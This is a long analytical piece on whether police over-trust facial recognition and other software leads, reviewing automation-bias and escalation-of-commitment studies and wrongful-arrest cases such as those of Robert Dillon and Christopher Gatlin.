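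In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people moved their numerical estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. They called this "algorithm appreciation". The effect was weaker among experienced forecasters, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did. A detective with twenty years' experience may have more in common with the forecasters.

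A score can also carry more authority than a neighbour's "I think it's him" because it looks like a measurement. Prosecutors in Jalil Richardson's case cited the software's 85% as one of their grounds. But there is little evidence that numbers alone carry this authority. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, a 2023 study of mock jurors, some participants read about an algorithm that scored how well two bullets matched, from 0 to 1. The researchers worried that participants would mistake the score for the probability that the defendant was involved in the crime, but found no sign that their estimates of that probability had shifted towards the score.

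### Reasons to expect less

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. If this effect, called algorithm aversion, carries over to police work, investigators should drop a suspect who has an alibi sooner when software named the suspect than when an informant did, because the alibi shows that the software was wrong.

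But an alibi reveals the algorithm's mistake only to someone who believes the alibi. Dietvorst's participants learned the true outcomes, so they knew when the algorithm had been wrong. A detective who thinks the suspect's employer is lying has no reason to think the algorithm was wrong. Police may also never find out about many of their false matches, which makes it hard for them to learn how often the software makes mistakes.

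The kind of task may matter too. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) observes that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as what is wrong with an engine or a patient. Researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasting, where everyone is sometimes wrong. Whether two photographs show the same man is a question of fact, so if this pattern holds, people should be prone to automation bias when judging a face match.

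De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

They could do this because they also had the call and hundreds of items of data about the family. When Donald Bussa took over the Shinola case, he had a name, some poor footage and a contractor who had watched the same footage. People can overrule a machine only if they have information that it did not use, and a detective who starts from a face match has to find that information.

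### Experiments that gave the same advice from both sources

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc designed their three Dutch studies to make the comparison missing from the older research. Participants imagined they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

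Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied a task closer to police work. They asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to judge pairs of faces, and excluded 33 who got easy pairs of celebrities wrong. Most of the volunteers saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from either a computer or a human. The labels were unrelated to the truth, with each pair labeled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half.

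In the newest comparison, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

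| Participants | What the researchers measured | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,509 Dutch citizens (two studies) | Followed the score against the written evaluation | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| 1,345 Dutch civil servants | Followed the score against the written evaluation | 4.8% | 8.6% |
| 223 American volunteers | Extra false matches when the label was "same" instead of "different" | 8.7 points | 8.3 points |
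| 236 West Point cadets | Changed their answer after the advice | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| 702 young members of the public | Changed their answer after the advice | 12.1% | 11.1% |

In the table, only the civil servants showed a statistically significant difference, and they followed the software less than the human source. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that used nationality as a warning sign. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the result to the scandal. That seems right, because the 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms showed no significant difference (6.9% against 8.8%).

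The other four differences all lean slightly towards software, so a small effect is possible. For the Dutch citizens, the margin of error allows for people following the algorithm's score anywhere from about 8% to about 15% of the time, against 10.5% for the consultants'. Kahn and colleagues also report that differences between the types of advice were significant in the full sample of 9,000 adults from which they drew their 702, a survey that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. With that many people, though, even a difference of one percentage point can be significant. (The switching rates in Kahn and colleagues' tables are about twice those in their text, so the comparisons between groups are more reliable than the levels.)

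The cadets cared much more about how reliable the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the software or analyst had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when testing was still under way. This matters for police because nobody holds accuracy equal in real investigations. A detective who writes "100% match" in a report, as one did in the Washington Post's records, believes that the software hardly ever errs. He would probably be slow to give up its suspect, and just as slow to give up a human examiner's if he trusted the examiner as much. So police could be slower to give up suspects named by software in practice, even if a machine source carries no more authority than an equally accurate human one.

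Knowledge of AI may also affect how much people rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew most were better calibrated. The cadets, who study AI as part of their training, followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Part of that gap may be due to timing, since the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Most police who run face searches have had little training of any kind. A US government report found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed a course in it.

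Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, because both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials. "Aversion" is a misleading name for this, because people were sticking to an answer they had just given, and the switching rates suggest they would have done much the same if a human analyst had disagreed with them.

### What a label does to the person comparing faces

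Howard and colleagues' experiment also measures how much knowing the first opinion weakens a second one. Volunteers who saw no label accepted 70% of the true pairs and 19% of the false ones. The figures were 72% and 25% with the label "same", and 66% and 17% with the label "different".

Signal detection theory splits such results into two parts, how well people can tell true pairs from false ones and how much resemblance they demand before they say "same":

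*sensitivity = z(true pairs accepted) − z(false pairs accepted)*

*criterion = −½ × [z(true pairs accepted) + z(false pairs accepted)]*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity was 1.24 with the label "same" and 1.38 with "different", a difference within the margin of error. The criterion, however, was 0.05 with "same" and 0.27 with "different". The volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones about equally well under either label, but they needed less resemblance to accept a pair that a person or a machine had already labelled "same".

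The label "same" modestly weakened a volunteer's judgment of "same" as evidence. Without a label, that judgment had a likelihood ratio of 70/19, or about 3.7, which would raise the top candidate in the worked example from 40% to 71%. With the label, the ratio was 72/25, or about 2.9, which would raise him to 66%. But a two-word label on a sheet of paper is a weak influence compared with a state police laboratory's report that it has found a match.

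Other studies suggest that conditions in police work would make the influence stronger. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (October 2025) states its main result in its title and also describes a 2018 experiment in which people followed an algorithm's labels even after researchers told them to ignore the labels. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) cites an experiment in which labels biased people more when the lower half of the face was covered, as the attacker's was by a surgical mask in Christopher Gatlin's case.

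Howard's volunteers were swayed equally by a human source and a machine source, although 18% had said beforehand that they did not trust other people to identify a person and only 8% had said this of computers. Surveys that ask police officers how much they trust facial recognition may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

### Random scores in a simulated face search

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested whether the software's confidence score changes what people see. They showed 149 American adults a surveillance image of a robber and three candidates whom a program had supposedly found, with scores of 98, 90 and 84. The researchers assigned the scores at random, and all three candidates were presumably innocent people who looked somewhat like the robber.

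Participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as most similar to the robber (4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7), followed by the candidates with a 90 (3.6) and an 84 (3.2). Oddly, the scores made no difference when participants had to say which candidate was the robber. Of the 110 who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with the 98, 31.8% the one with the 90 and 33.6% the one with the 84.

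Some of the effect in the first result may also come from position, because the candidate with the highest score always came first on the page. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 study in which researchers shuffled the results of real fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. A detective who receives a ranked list gets both cues, the score and the position.

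In a second task, participants saw three other candidates, each with a random biographical detail instead of a score. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes before. Gossip about a suspect's past swayed participants, while the machine's score in the first task had not. The comparison is rough, though, because the men in this task were Black and those in the first were white, while most participants were white.

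Another candidate's biography stated that he had been in prison at the time of the robbery, yet 22 of the 84 picked him. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that many noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. This is plausible, since only 21 of the 149 participants passed the attention check as the researchers had planned it. Even so, this experiment comes closer than the others to showing what people do when a face search returns someone who can't be guilty. It had no version in which a person supplied the candidates.

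### Officers who already have an opinion

Selective adherence is following advice when it fits what one already believes and ignoring it when it does not. It predicts that police will be sceptical of some software leads and too ready to believe others. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested this on 124 Dutch police officers in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023). The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to choose one of two places to block the offender's escape. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places. Interviews with officers had shown which place police would normally prefer. After a cash machine robbery, for example, police expect the robbers to head for the motorway in a fast car.

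Officers trusted the recommendation more when it matched that professional judgement. Explaining the system's reasons made no significant difference.

| Recommendation | Trust without explanation (1 to 7) | Trust with explanation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Selten and colleagues overstate their finding when they write that officers trust AI only when it confirms what they already thought. Even recommendations that contradicted their view scored well above 4, the middle of the scale. The study does make blind faith in software look unlikely, at least among officers who know the task well. It had no human adviser, so it can't show whether officers would have treated a colleague's suggestion differently.

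Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found weak signs of selective adherence in their second study. When the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, participants of Dutch descent followed the score 12.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch surname. The pattern was no stronger for the algorithm than for the consultants, and it was reversed among the civil servants. If the pattern is real, officers will scrutinize a lead less when it fits their stereotypes, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person.

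### When the lead comes first

In most of these experiments, people had an opinion, or good grounds for one, when they considered the advice. The cadets had already identified the aircraft. The Dutch officers knew how robbers escape, and the school board members could read the personnel officer's evaluation next to the score. When the advice was wrong, loyalty to their own judgement made them less likely to follow it.

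Kahn and colleagues give an example of the same thing from 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

A face match usually arrives when the detective has no suspect and so no opinion to defend. He looks at the two pictures, agrees that they are alike, and puts the name in a request for a lineup or a warrant. By the time an alibi turns up, he already believes the software's suspect is the right one. Deference to the software and loyalty to his own belief would then both lead him to discount the alibi, whereas in the experiments the two had opposite effects. This is an inference from the design of the studies, and none of them tested it.

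Experiments by Agudo and colleagues address part of this question. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave the correct assessment in the first two cases and the opposite of what the witnesses said in the third. In the third case, 66% of people who gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment were correct, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first.

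The people in the first group had not yet seen the wrong assessment when they gave that judgement, so the comparison shows that wrong advice does harm, not that timing matters. Once both groups had seen it, their accuracy was similar, at 43% and 34%, a difference that could easily be chance. Committing to an opinion first gave people little protection. However, Agudo and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment about food in which people who judged first were more accurate and followed wrong AI advice less often.

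Their second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, better shows how much a wrong assessment can change someone's judgment. When all the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who hadn't seen the AI's assessment put the defendant's guilt at 18 out of 100 on average. Those who had seen the AI wrongly rate him as probably guilty put it at 28, so they still thought him probably innocent. But they had read five clear witness statements *before* the AI's verdict, whereas a detective who gets the name first has no comparable evidence to weigh against it.

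A detective who adopts an informant's suspect also comes to treat the choice as his own, so loyalty to it would lead him to discount evidence that the suspect is innocent, just as it would if software had supplied the name. Software would add only whatever extra deference detectives give it. The order of events explains how the experiments could have missed such deference, but not why it should be large. In the case of Kimberlee Williams, detectives skipped the same checks whether or not they knew that software had named her, which suggests that the extra deference may be small.

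The experiments may also have missed it because their participants had never used the system before, while pilots work with reliable automation every day. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer whose last twenty matches led to guilty pleas might defer to the next one when a first-time user would not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect deference to grow with such experience and recommend studies in which people use the same system repeatedly.

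### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how investigators respond to evidence clearing a suspect when software named him and when a person did, though such a test would not be hard to design. Howard and colleagues varied the source but did not include evidence that cleared the suspect.

In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) gave 293 current and future German police officers a real Dutch wrongful conviction case, and measured how guilty the officers thought the innocent suspect was and what they proposed to do next. A test of machine authority could use the same measures and a similar file, changing one paragraph between versions. In one version, a facial recognition system picks the suspect from a database. In another, a trained examiner does. A third could use a member of the public who recognised him on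 the news, since detectives may trust an examiner as much as a computer but a member of the public much less.

Every version would give the source the same track record, worded so that it is hard to misread: "Of every 100 people named in this way, 40 turned out to be the offender." The Dutch studies said only "95% accurate", which doesn't tell people what the figure refers to. The researchers would also have to ask officers whether they believed the record. Otherwise they would mistake an officer who still thinks the software is nearly always right for one who resists evidence.

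Officers would then rate the suspect's guilt, read either his work record or an irrelevant document, and rate his guilt again. If the software's suspect gets a higher first rating than the person's suspect, and the work record lowers the odds of guilt by the same factor for both, officers overrate the software but treat the evidence fairly. If the first ratings are equal and the work record lowers the rating less for the software's suspect, the claim is true in its strongest form. If it lowers his rating more, officers are showing algorithm aversion. Some officers should skip the first rating, because Barbara O'Brien's work suggests that committing to a suspect early can itself create bias.

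Another group of officers would read enough of the file to form a view before learning the suspect's name. If the inference about timing is right, whether the name came from an algorithm or a person should matter more to officers who get it at the start.

The test would need a lot of officers. A common rule for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups is

*number in each group ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²*

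where *δ* is the difference to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If officers' changes in rating have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, detecting a 10-point difference between software and examiner takes about 100 officers in each group, and a 5-point difference takes about 400. Selten and colleagues had 124 officers altogether. A study of that size could find no difference and still leave room for one that matters.

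The researchers should study the officers' proposed next steps as closely as their ratings, because an officer who lowers a rating from 70 to 40 may still apply for a warrant. Officers should write these steps themselves, since a list of options would remind them to call the employer. The researchers should also ask directly whether the officer would release the suspect, keep investigating him or apply for a warrant.

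## Why commitment grows after an arrest

Officers can keep holding a suspect after they begin to doubt the case. Alvi Choudhury says the officers who came to interview him already knew he was the wrong man, but he was still in a cell. Research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action, may help explain this. If the theory applies to police work, each step after a suspect is named, from warrant to arrest to charge, makes it harder for officers to go back.

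### Staw's investment experiment

The research goes back to *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1974), a working paper that Barry Staw published as a journal article in 1976. Staw had 240 business students play the financial vice-president of a company with two divisions. Some chose which division should get $10 million for research, saw figures showing that that division had since done well or badly, and then split another $20 million between the two divisions. The others made only the second decision, after reading that somebody else had made the first.

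Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the $20 million. In each of the other three groups, the division that had received the first money got between $8 million and $10 million on average. Students who inherited a failing division gave it nearly half the new money, about what someone with no opinion would give. Faster Than Normal, a business website, wrongly describes these students as cutting the division's funding.

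The usual explanation is self-justification, in which people spend more to prove that their first decision was sound. But students who had chosen a division presumably also thought better of its prospects than students who had been assigned one, and they may have spent more for that reason.

In 2012, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined the results of many escalation studies and found that people tended to escalate more when they were responsible for the first decision and when they had already spent more. But FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a failed 2021 replication of Staw's own experiment and a 2022 replication with mixed results. Responsibility probably matters in some situations, but it is a less dependable cause of escalation than the experiment's fame suggests.

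Most of the early studies used students, but Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, studied a working organisation. They found conditional support for having different people make the first decision and the later ones.

Fear of being judged by others also seems to strengthen commitment. *A Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) describes a 1979 study by Frederick Fox and Staw in which people in the role of administrators put the most into a failing policy when their jobs were at risk and they had to justify themselves to a sceptical board. It also cites experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, which found that people tend to weigh the evidence more evenly when they know in advance that they will have to explain a decision to listeners whose views they don't know. If they find out only after they have committed themselves, they look for reasons why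 they were right.

### What reversal costs at each stage

Police and prosecutors can commit themselves at several points in a criminal case. The entries in this table are inferences from how cases run, and nobody has measured them.

| Stage | What police or prosecutors have put in | What going back would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant application | Weeks of work and an officer's sworn statement | Little, except that the case has no suspect again |
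| Arrest | Officers' time and the suspect's freedom | Explaining the arrest to supervisors and perhaps to a court |
| Charge | A prosecutor's public position that the suspect is guilty | Telling the victim, the police and the court that it was wrong |
| Detention | Weeks or months of the suspect's life | Admitting to a mistake that gets worse every day |
| Defence of a lawsuit | Legal fees and an official account of events | Damages, and an admission that other plaintiffs can quote |

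The losses in the two columns affect a decision differently. Nobody can recover what is already spent, so it is no reason to go on. The losses from going back are still to come, so a prosecutor who cares about his own career has a selfish but logical reason to consider them.

Suppose a prosecutor counts pursuing an innocent man as a harm *H* and dropping a case against a guilty one as a harm *G*. Backing down would cost him *R*. If the probability of guilt is *p*, he does better by his own lights to drop the case when

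*(1 − p) × H > p × G + R*

which is the same as

*p < (H − R) / (H + G)*

If *H* and *G* are both 1 and backing down carries no penalty (*R* = 0), the prosecutor drops the case when the probability of guilt is below 50%. If a public arrest raises *R* to 0.5, he drops it only below 25%. So a prosecutor who thinks there is a 30% chance that the suspect is guilty would drop the case before the arrest but continue it afterwards, even though his estimate hasn't changed.

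Self-justification would instead raise *p*, the prosecutor's own estimate of guilt. The two explanations are hard for an observer to tell apart because the suspect stays in jail either way. An experiment should be able to distinguish them by asking people to rate the suspect's guilt, since only self-justification would change the ratings.

### Does an arrest change how police see a suspect?

*The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, a 2018 study by Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, tested this on 60 Swedish police officers with an average of 14 years' experience as investigators. Each officer read twelve short cases, written so that the decision whether to arrest was a close one. The officer made that decision in four cases, a colleague had made it in another four, and a prosecutor had made it in the remaining four. For each case, the officer then wrote six questions for an interview with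 the suspect and rated how trustworthy the suspect's answer was. The answer was a denial in ten of the twelve cases.

Raters who did not know what anyone had decided scored the questions from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and higher scores meant that a question presumed guilt. "What happened before the police arrived?" would be neutral, while "Why did you point a gun at her?" presumes guilt if the suspect denies doing so.

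| Who decided | Questions if apprehended | Questions if not | Trust if apprehended (1 to 7) | Trust if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | 5.30 | 4.22 | 2.83 | 3.66 |
| A colleague | 5.17 | 4.47 | 3.22 | 3.30 |
| A prosecutor | 5.22 | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.96 |

Officers asked more guilt-presuming questions when a suspect had been apprehended, no matter who had made the decision. Lidén and colleagues had hoped that changing the decision-maker would reduce this bias, but the questions for apprehended suspects hardly differed between the three rows. The results for trust fit Staw's theory better. Only officers who had made the decision themselves trusted suspects significantly less after an apprehension than after a decision not to apprehend.

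The results for colleagues and prosecutors are the most reliable, because the researchers controlled which suspects had been apprehended. They are also hard to explain by escalation, because these officers had invested nothing and had no decision of their own to defend, yet they asked more hostile questions after learning of an apprehension. They may have taken it as a sign that their colleague had good grounds. But the colleague had only the evidence in the case they had just read, so treating the apprehension as further evidence counts that evidence twice.

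The officers' own decisions are harder to interpret, because an officer who found a suspect unconvincing was probably more likely both to apprehend him and to ask him hostile questions. Lidén and colleagues found that the cases in which officers chose to apprehend were not ones that generally drew more guilt-presuming questions. That rules out a difference between cases as the explanation, but some officers may still have been more suspicious than others about the same case.

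Sixty law and psychology students showed a similar pattern, with a larger effect on the questions. In both groups, the effect disappeared when people picked six questions from a list of twelve instead of writing their own. An apprehension may therefore influence which questions come to mind more than which ones people approve of.

Fahsing and Ask found no clear narrowing of explanations after an arrest, but commitment to the suspect may still grow. They cautioned that the one sentence used to represent an arrest in their first study may have been too weak. They also measured the explanations officers could list, not how committed officers were to one of them. An officer may be able to list five theories of a crime and still question the man in custody as if he did it.

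### Having to persuade others

Once a prosecutor has filed charges, success depends on convincing a jury. O'Brien argues that because the verdict is usually the only feedback a prosecutor gets, this is the wrong kind of accountability to encourage a fair-minded review of the evidence. She tested this argument with her murder file, in which the early evidence points to Bill Briggs and later details raise doubts.

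In the first experiment, 123 students read the file and named a suspect halfway through. Some expected to record a five-minute argument, which other people would rate for persuasiveness. Others expected an interviewer to compare their answer with the court's verdict, or their methods with an expert's. A control group expected none of these.

| What readers expected others to judge | Effect of doubtful evidence on certainty about Briggs (−2 to 2) | Next steps about Briggs, out of three | Shift in general opinions towards his guilt |
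|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.76 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Whether they got the right answer | −0.65 | 1.02 | 0.14 |
| How they investigated | −0.57 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| How persuasive they were | −0.16 | 1.54 | 0.25 |

The doubtful evidence included the shop assistant's memory of a goatee, which Briggs never had. This evidence made the average reader in every group less certain of his guilt, but it had little effect on those who had to persuade others. They also changed their views on general questions, such as how far to trust a lineup pick, in whichever direction helped the case against him.

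In the second experiment, 96 paid volunteers competed for a $50 gift certificate. Again, those who expected to persuade others chose more steps about Briggs, asked for more of the reports on him, and better remembered the facts against him. O'Brien reports effects on fewer measures this time, and does not report one on how participants read doubtful evidence.

Participants in the second experiment did not have to name a suspect, so they had no stated position to defend. Expecting to have to persuade someone was enough to bias them. The bias O'Brien found is therefore not really escalation, and it could begin well before a charge. For example, an officer writing a warrant application also has to persuade someone.

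The other two kinds of accountability made no difference in either experiment. O'Brien suspects that her instructions did not make those readers feel accountable, or that people with no training did not know what a good investigation looks like. In an earlier study by Itamar Simonson and Staw, people who had to justify how they made a decision stuck to it less than people who had to justify its result.

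O'Brien's readers were students, not prosecutors. She points out that bankers and doctors show similar biases in their own work, and that prosecutors have much more to defend. Prosecutors also work under the institutional pressures that Findley and Scott described. But they have rules to follow and may have seen cases collapse, so the effect may not be the same size in prosecutors as in students.

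Her real-life example is the Central Park jogger case. In 2002, another man confessed to a rape for which five teenagers had gone to prison, and his DNA matched. A senior prosecutor remained certain that the teenagers were guilty. She suggested that the man had finished an attack they began, although none of them had mentioned him in their confessions. The prosecutor may have been justifying the prosecution, but she may also have sincerely trusted the five confessions, as the jury had.

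### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, twice asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. A sheriff's sergeant ran a facial recognition search, according to the ACLU's complaint in a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers. The complaint gives only Dillon's side. The ACLU believes the images used in the search were phone pictures of a computer screen showing the footage. On December 15, the sergeant wrote to the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, who noted "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

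O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Dillon remembers O'Connell replying, "I'm convinced it's you."

The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer. On January 10 she picked Dillon from six photos and wrote that she was 100% sure. Two days later, an analyst searched licence plate reader records and found no trace of either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. The file has no entries between January 19 and July 31, when O'Connell asked for a warrant.

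His application contained the 93% and the manager's pick. According to the ACLU, it left out the plate search, the phone call, the manager's remark about a regular customer and the distance to Dillon's home. A deputy arrested Dillon on August 26, 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charge on October 24.

The manager had seen the man several times, which matters more for identifying him than whether she had followed what he said to the girl. The ACLU stresses that she had not, but Dillon's address is a better objection. On the figures used earlier, a match and one pick of a look-alike together give a 57% probability of guilt. If the plate readers would have missed a guilty man's car half the time, the plate search lowers that to 40%. If a restaurant's regular is one-tenth as likely as an innocent look-alike to live that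 far away, the distance lowers it further, to 6%. O'Connell knew both facts, but the judge who signed the warrant apparently knew neither.

Escalation is a poor explanation for O'Connell's initial certainty. If Dillon remembers the call correctly, O'Connell was convinced within hours of hearing Dillon's name, before he had done anything to Dillon that he would need to justify. He seems to have trusted the match, or his own comparison of the pictures. Commitment could have influenced him later, when he had a witness's signature and had to decide whether a plate search that found nothing mattered.

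### When software made the first choice

If escalation depends on responsibility for the first decision, a false match should be easier to drop than a detective's own hunch, because software and the person who ran it chose the name. The results from Dunegan and colleagues weakly support this, as do the Swedish police's trust ratings, which were less harsh for suspects someone else had apprehended. But the officers' questions to those suspects were about as hostile, and in all these studies a person made the first decision.

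Detectives also rarely leave the whole decision to the software. Jacksonville Beach's written policy requires officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search result. So O'Connell looked at the two pictures and formed a judgment of his own to defend. Such rules are meant to protect suspects from the software. If Staw was right about responsibility, they could also make an officer more committed to the belief that the suspect is guilty, though nobody seems to have studied this in police work.

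Software might also make it safer for an officer to persist with a suspect, because the officer can show the match to a sceptical supervisor. O'Connell's application described the man the manager had picked as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". This wording makes the manager's pick and the software's match look like two separate sources, and it places some of the responsibility on another agency.

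Christopher Gatlin's case suggests that officers do not always try to hide behind the software. The police complaint against him said only that he "has been identified", according to The Washington Post, without mentioning how police had found him. Officers who wanted to blame the software would have named it. Citing the software also does not always protect officers much. The sheriff of Jacksonville has said he would probably throw out anyone who offered him a face match as probable cause.

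An officer who wants to back down can use the same excuse. It is easier to say "The computer got it wrong" than "I got it wrong", so a match could lower *R*, the cost of reversal. Thames Valley Police used a similar excuse when they said that bias in the technology may have led to Choudhury's arrest. Whether software makes officers more or less stubborn may therefore depend on whether their department treats a match as a good reason for an arrest, which makes it safe to persist, or treats false matches as routine, which makes it easy to let people go.

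### Commitment, delay, caseload or concealment

An officer's commitment may keep a suspect in jail for months while evidence in his favour sits in a file. Long detention and unused evidence are signs of such commitment, but other causes would leave a similar record.

| Explanation | What should distinguish it |
|---|---|
| Commitment | After bad news, officers put more effort into proving guilt |
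| Delay | Nothing happens on either side of the case |
| Caseload | The same officers skip the same steps in cases where they have arrested nobody |
| Concealment | Officers know that evidence matters and keep it from the judge or the defence |

The length of a detention is, by itself, weak evidence of growing commitment. Angela Lipps spent 108 days in jail waiting for officers to collect her. Gatlin's 16-month detention also had several causes, including a $75,000 cash bond he could not pay and his cutting off an ankle monitor.

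The best evidence in Gatlin's favour was a body-camera video showing a detective steering the victim towards his picture in the lineup. It emerged only months after the arrest, when an officer mentioned it in a deposition. A spokesman for the prosecutor told the Post that the attorney on the case had not known about the video until then, but both sides already had a police report that mentioned it. The simplest explanation is that nobody read the report carefully. A judge watched the video at a hearing in February 2024 and immediately threw out the identification. That left prosecutors with no evidence, so even a deeply committed prosecutor would have had to drop the case.

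At the same hearing, Gatlin's lawyer took the lead detective, Matthew Shute, through the steps he had followed and asked whether he considered them a reliable way to identify a suspect. "I do not," Shute answered. Someone trying to justify his own decision would be unlikely to say that, although Shute was under oath and the video was hard to defend. The judge thought a detective had been overzealous in trying to solve the crime, and police want to solve a crime even before they arrest anyone.

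Dillon's case is harder to classify. Six months without an entry look like delay or a heavy caseload, because a committed officer would have kept adding to the case. O'Connell had also asked for the plate search himself, which could have helped clear Dillon. The ACLU calls leaving the result out of the application a deliberate omission or reckless disregard for the truth, and it also alleges that he never recorded the phone call. The city told the Phoenix, a news outlet whose report News From The States carried, that it does not comment on pending litigation, so O'Connell's reasons are not public.

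An officer who was sure of Dillon's guilt might have left out the plate search because he thought it proved nothing, since Dillon could have traveled in someone else's car. But if the plate readers had recorded Dillon's truck near the restaurant, O'Connell would very likely have mentioned it in the application. If the ACLU's account is right, the omission is therefore good evidence that he was building a case, but it doesn't show whether he knew he was misleading the judge.

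## Leads from location data, sensors and accounting software

Scott O'Connell had a computer's score for Robert Dillon's face, but he could also look at two pictures and see a likeness. Face matches are therefore an imperfect test of trust in software, because the likeness investigators see may do much to persuade them. A phone's location record or a shortfall in a set of accounts gives an investigator no likeness to check. Someone who holds on to such a lead must do so because they trust the output, have other evidence, or stand to lose something if the output is wrong.

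### From an output to a suspect

These systems record much less than who committed a crime, and police have to supply the rest.

| System | What it outputs | What police must add |
|---|---|---|
| Phone location records | An estimate of where a device was at a certain time, linked to an account | The account's owner was carrying the device, and was there to commit the crime |
| Licence plate reader | The characters it read, with a photo, a time and a place, and an alert if they match a list of wanted plates | The reading is correct, the list is up to date, and the driver is the offender |
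| Gunshot sensors | A time and an estimated place for a sound classified as gunfire | It was the shot that hit the victim, and this person fired it |
| Accounting software | The gap between the cash a branch should hold and the cash someone counted | Money is really missing, someone stole it, and this person is the thief |

The added steps are easy to overlook because each one seems safe to assume. But if each of three steps has a 90% chance of being correct, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are correct is only about 73%.

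### Twenty minutes, a week and almost a year

In March 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of Denise Green's licence plate and flagged her car as stolen. The stolen plate belonged to a grey GMC truck, but Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. According to the federal appeals court that revived her lawsuit in 2014, the reader's photo was too blurred to check, and the sergeant who stopped her had not read her full plate. Officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her, then let her go after about twenty minutes, once they had run the correct plate. They had failed to check the alert, but nothing suggests that they resisted correcting the mistake.

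Police in Avondale, Arizona, arrested Jorge Molina in December 2018 for a murder nine months earlier, and he spent almost a week in jail, The New York Times reported in 2019. Google had given police records of devices near the scene under a warrant, and police told Molina that his phone had been there. They also had video of someone shooting from a white Honda Civic, the model he owned, though it didn't show the plate or the attacker. A friend said she had been with him at his home at about the time of the shooting, and had texts and ride receipts to support her account. His lawyer found that Molina had sometimes signed in to his Google account on other people's phones, which can make one person appear to be in two places at once.

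Police later arrested Molina's mother's former boyfriend, who had sometimes used the car. It isn't clear whether he also had a phone signed in to Molina's account. If he did, the car and the location record pointed to Molina for the same reason, and police were wrong to treat them as separate evidence.

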